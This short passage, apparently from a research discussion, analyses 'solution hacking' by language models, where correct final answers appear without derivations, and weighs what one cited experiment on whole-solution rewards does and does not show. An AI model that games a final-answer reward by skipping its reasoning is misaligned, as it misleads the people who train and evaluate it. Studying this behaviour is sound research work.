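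The closest thing to a controlled test for solution hacking is Mang and colleagues' experiment, in which rewarding the whole solution instead of the final answer made correct answers with no derivation much rarer. This shows that the choice of reward affects how often a model skips the derivation, but it doesn't show whether training on final answers had made skipping more common.
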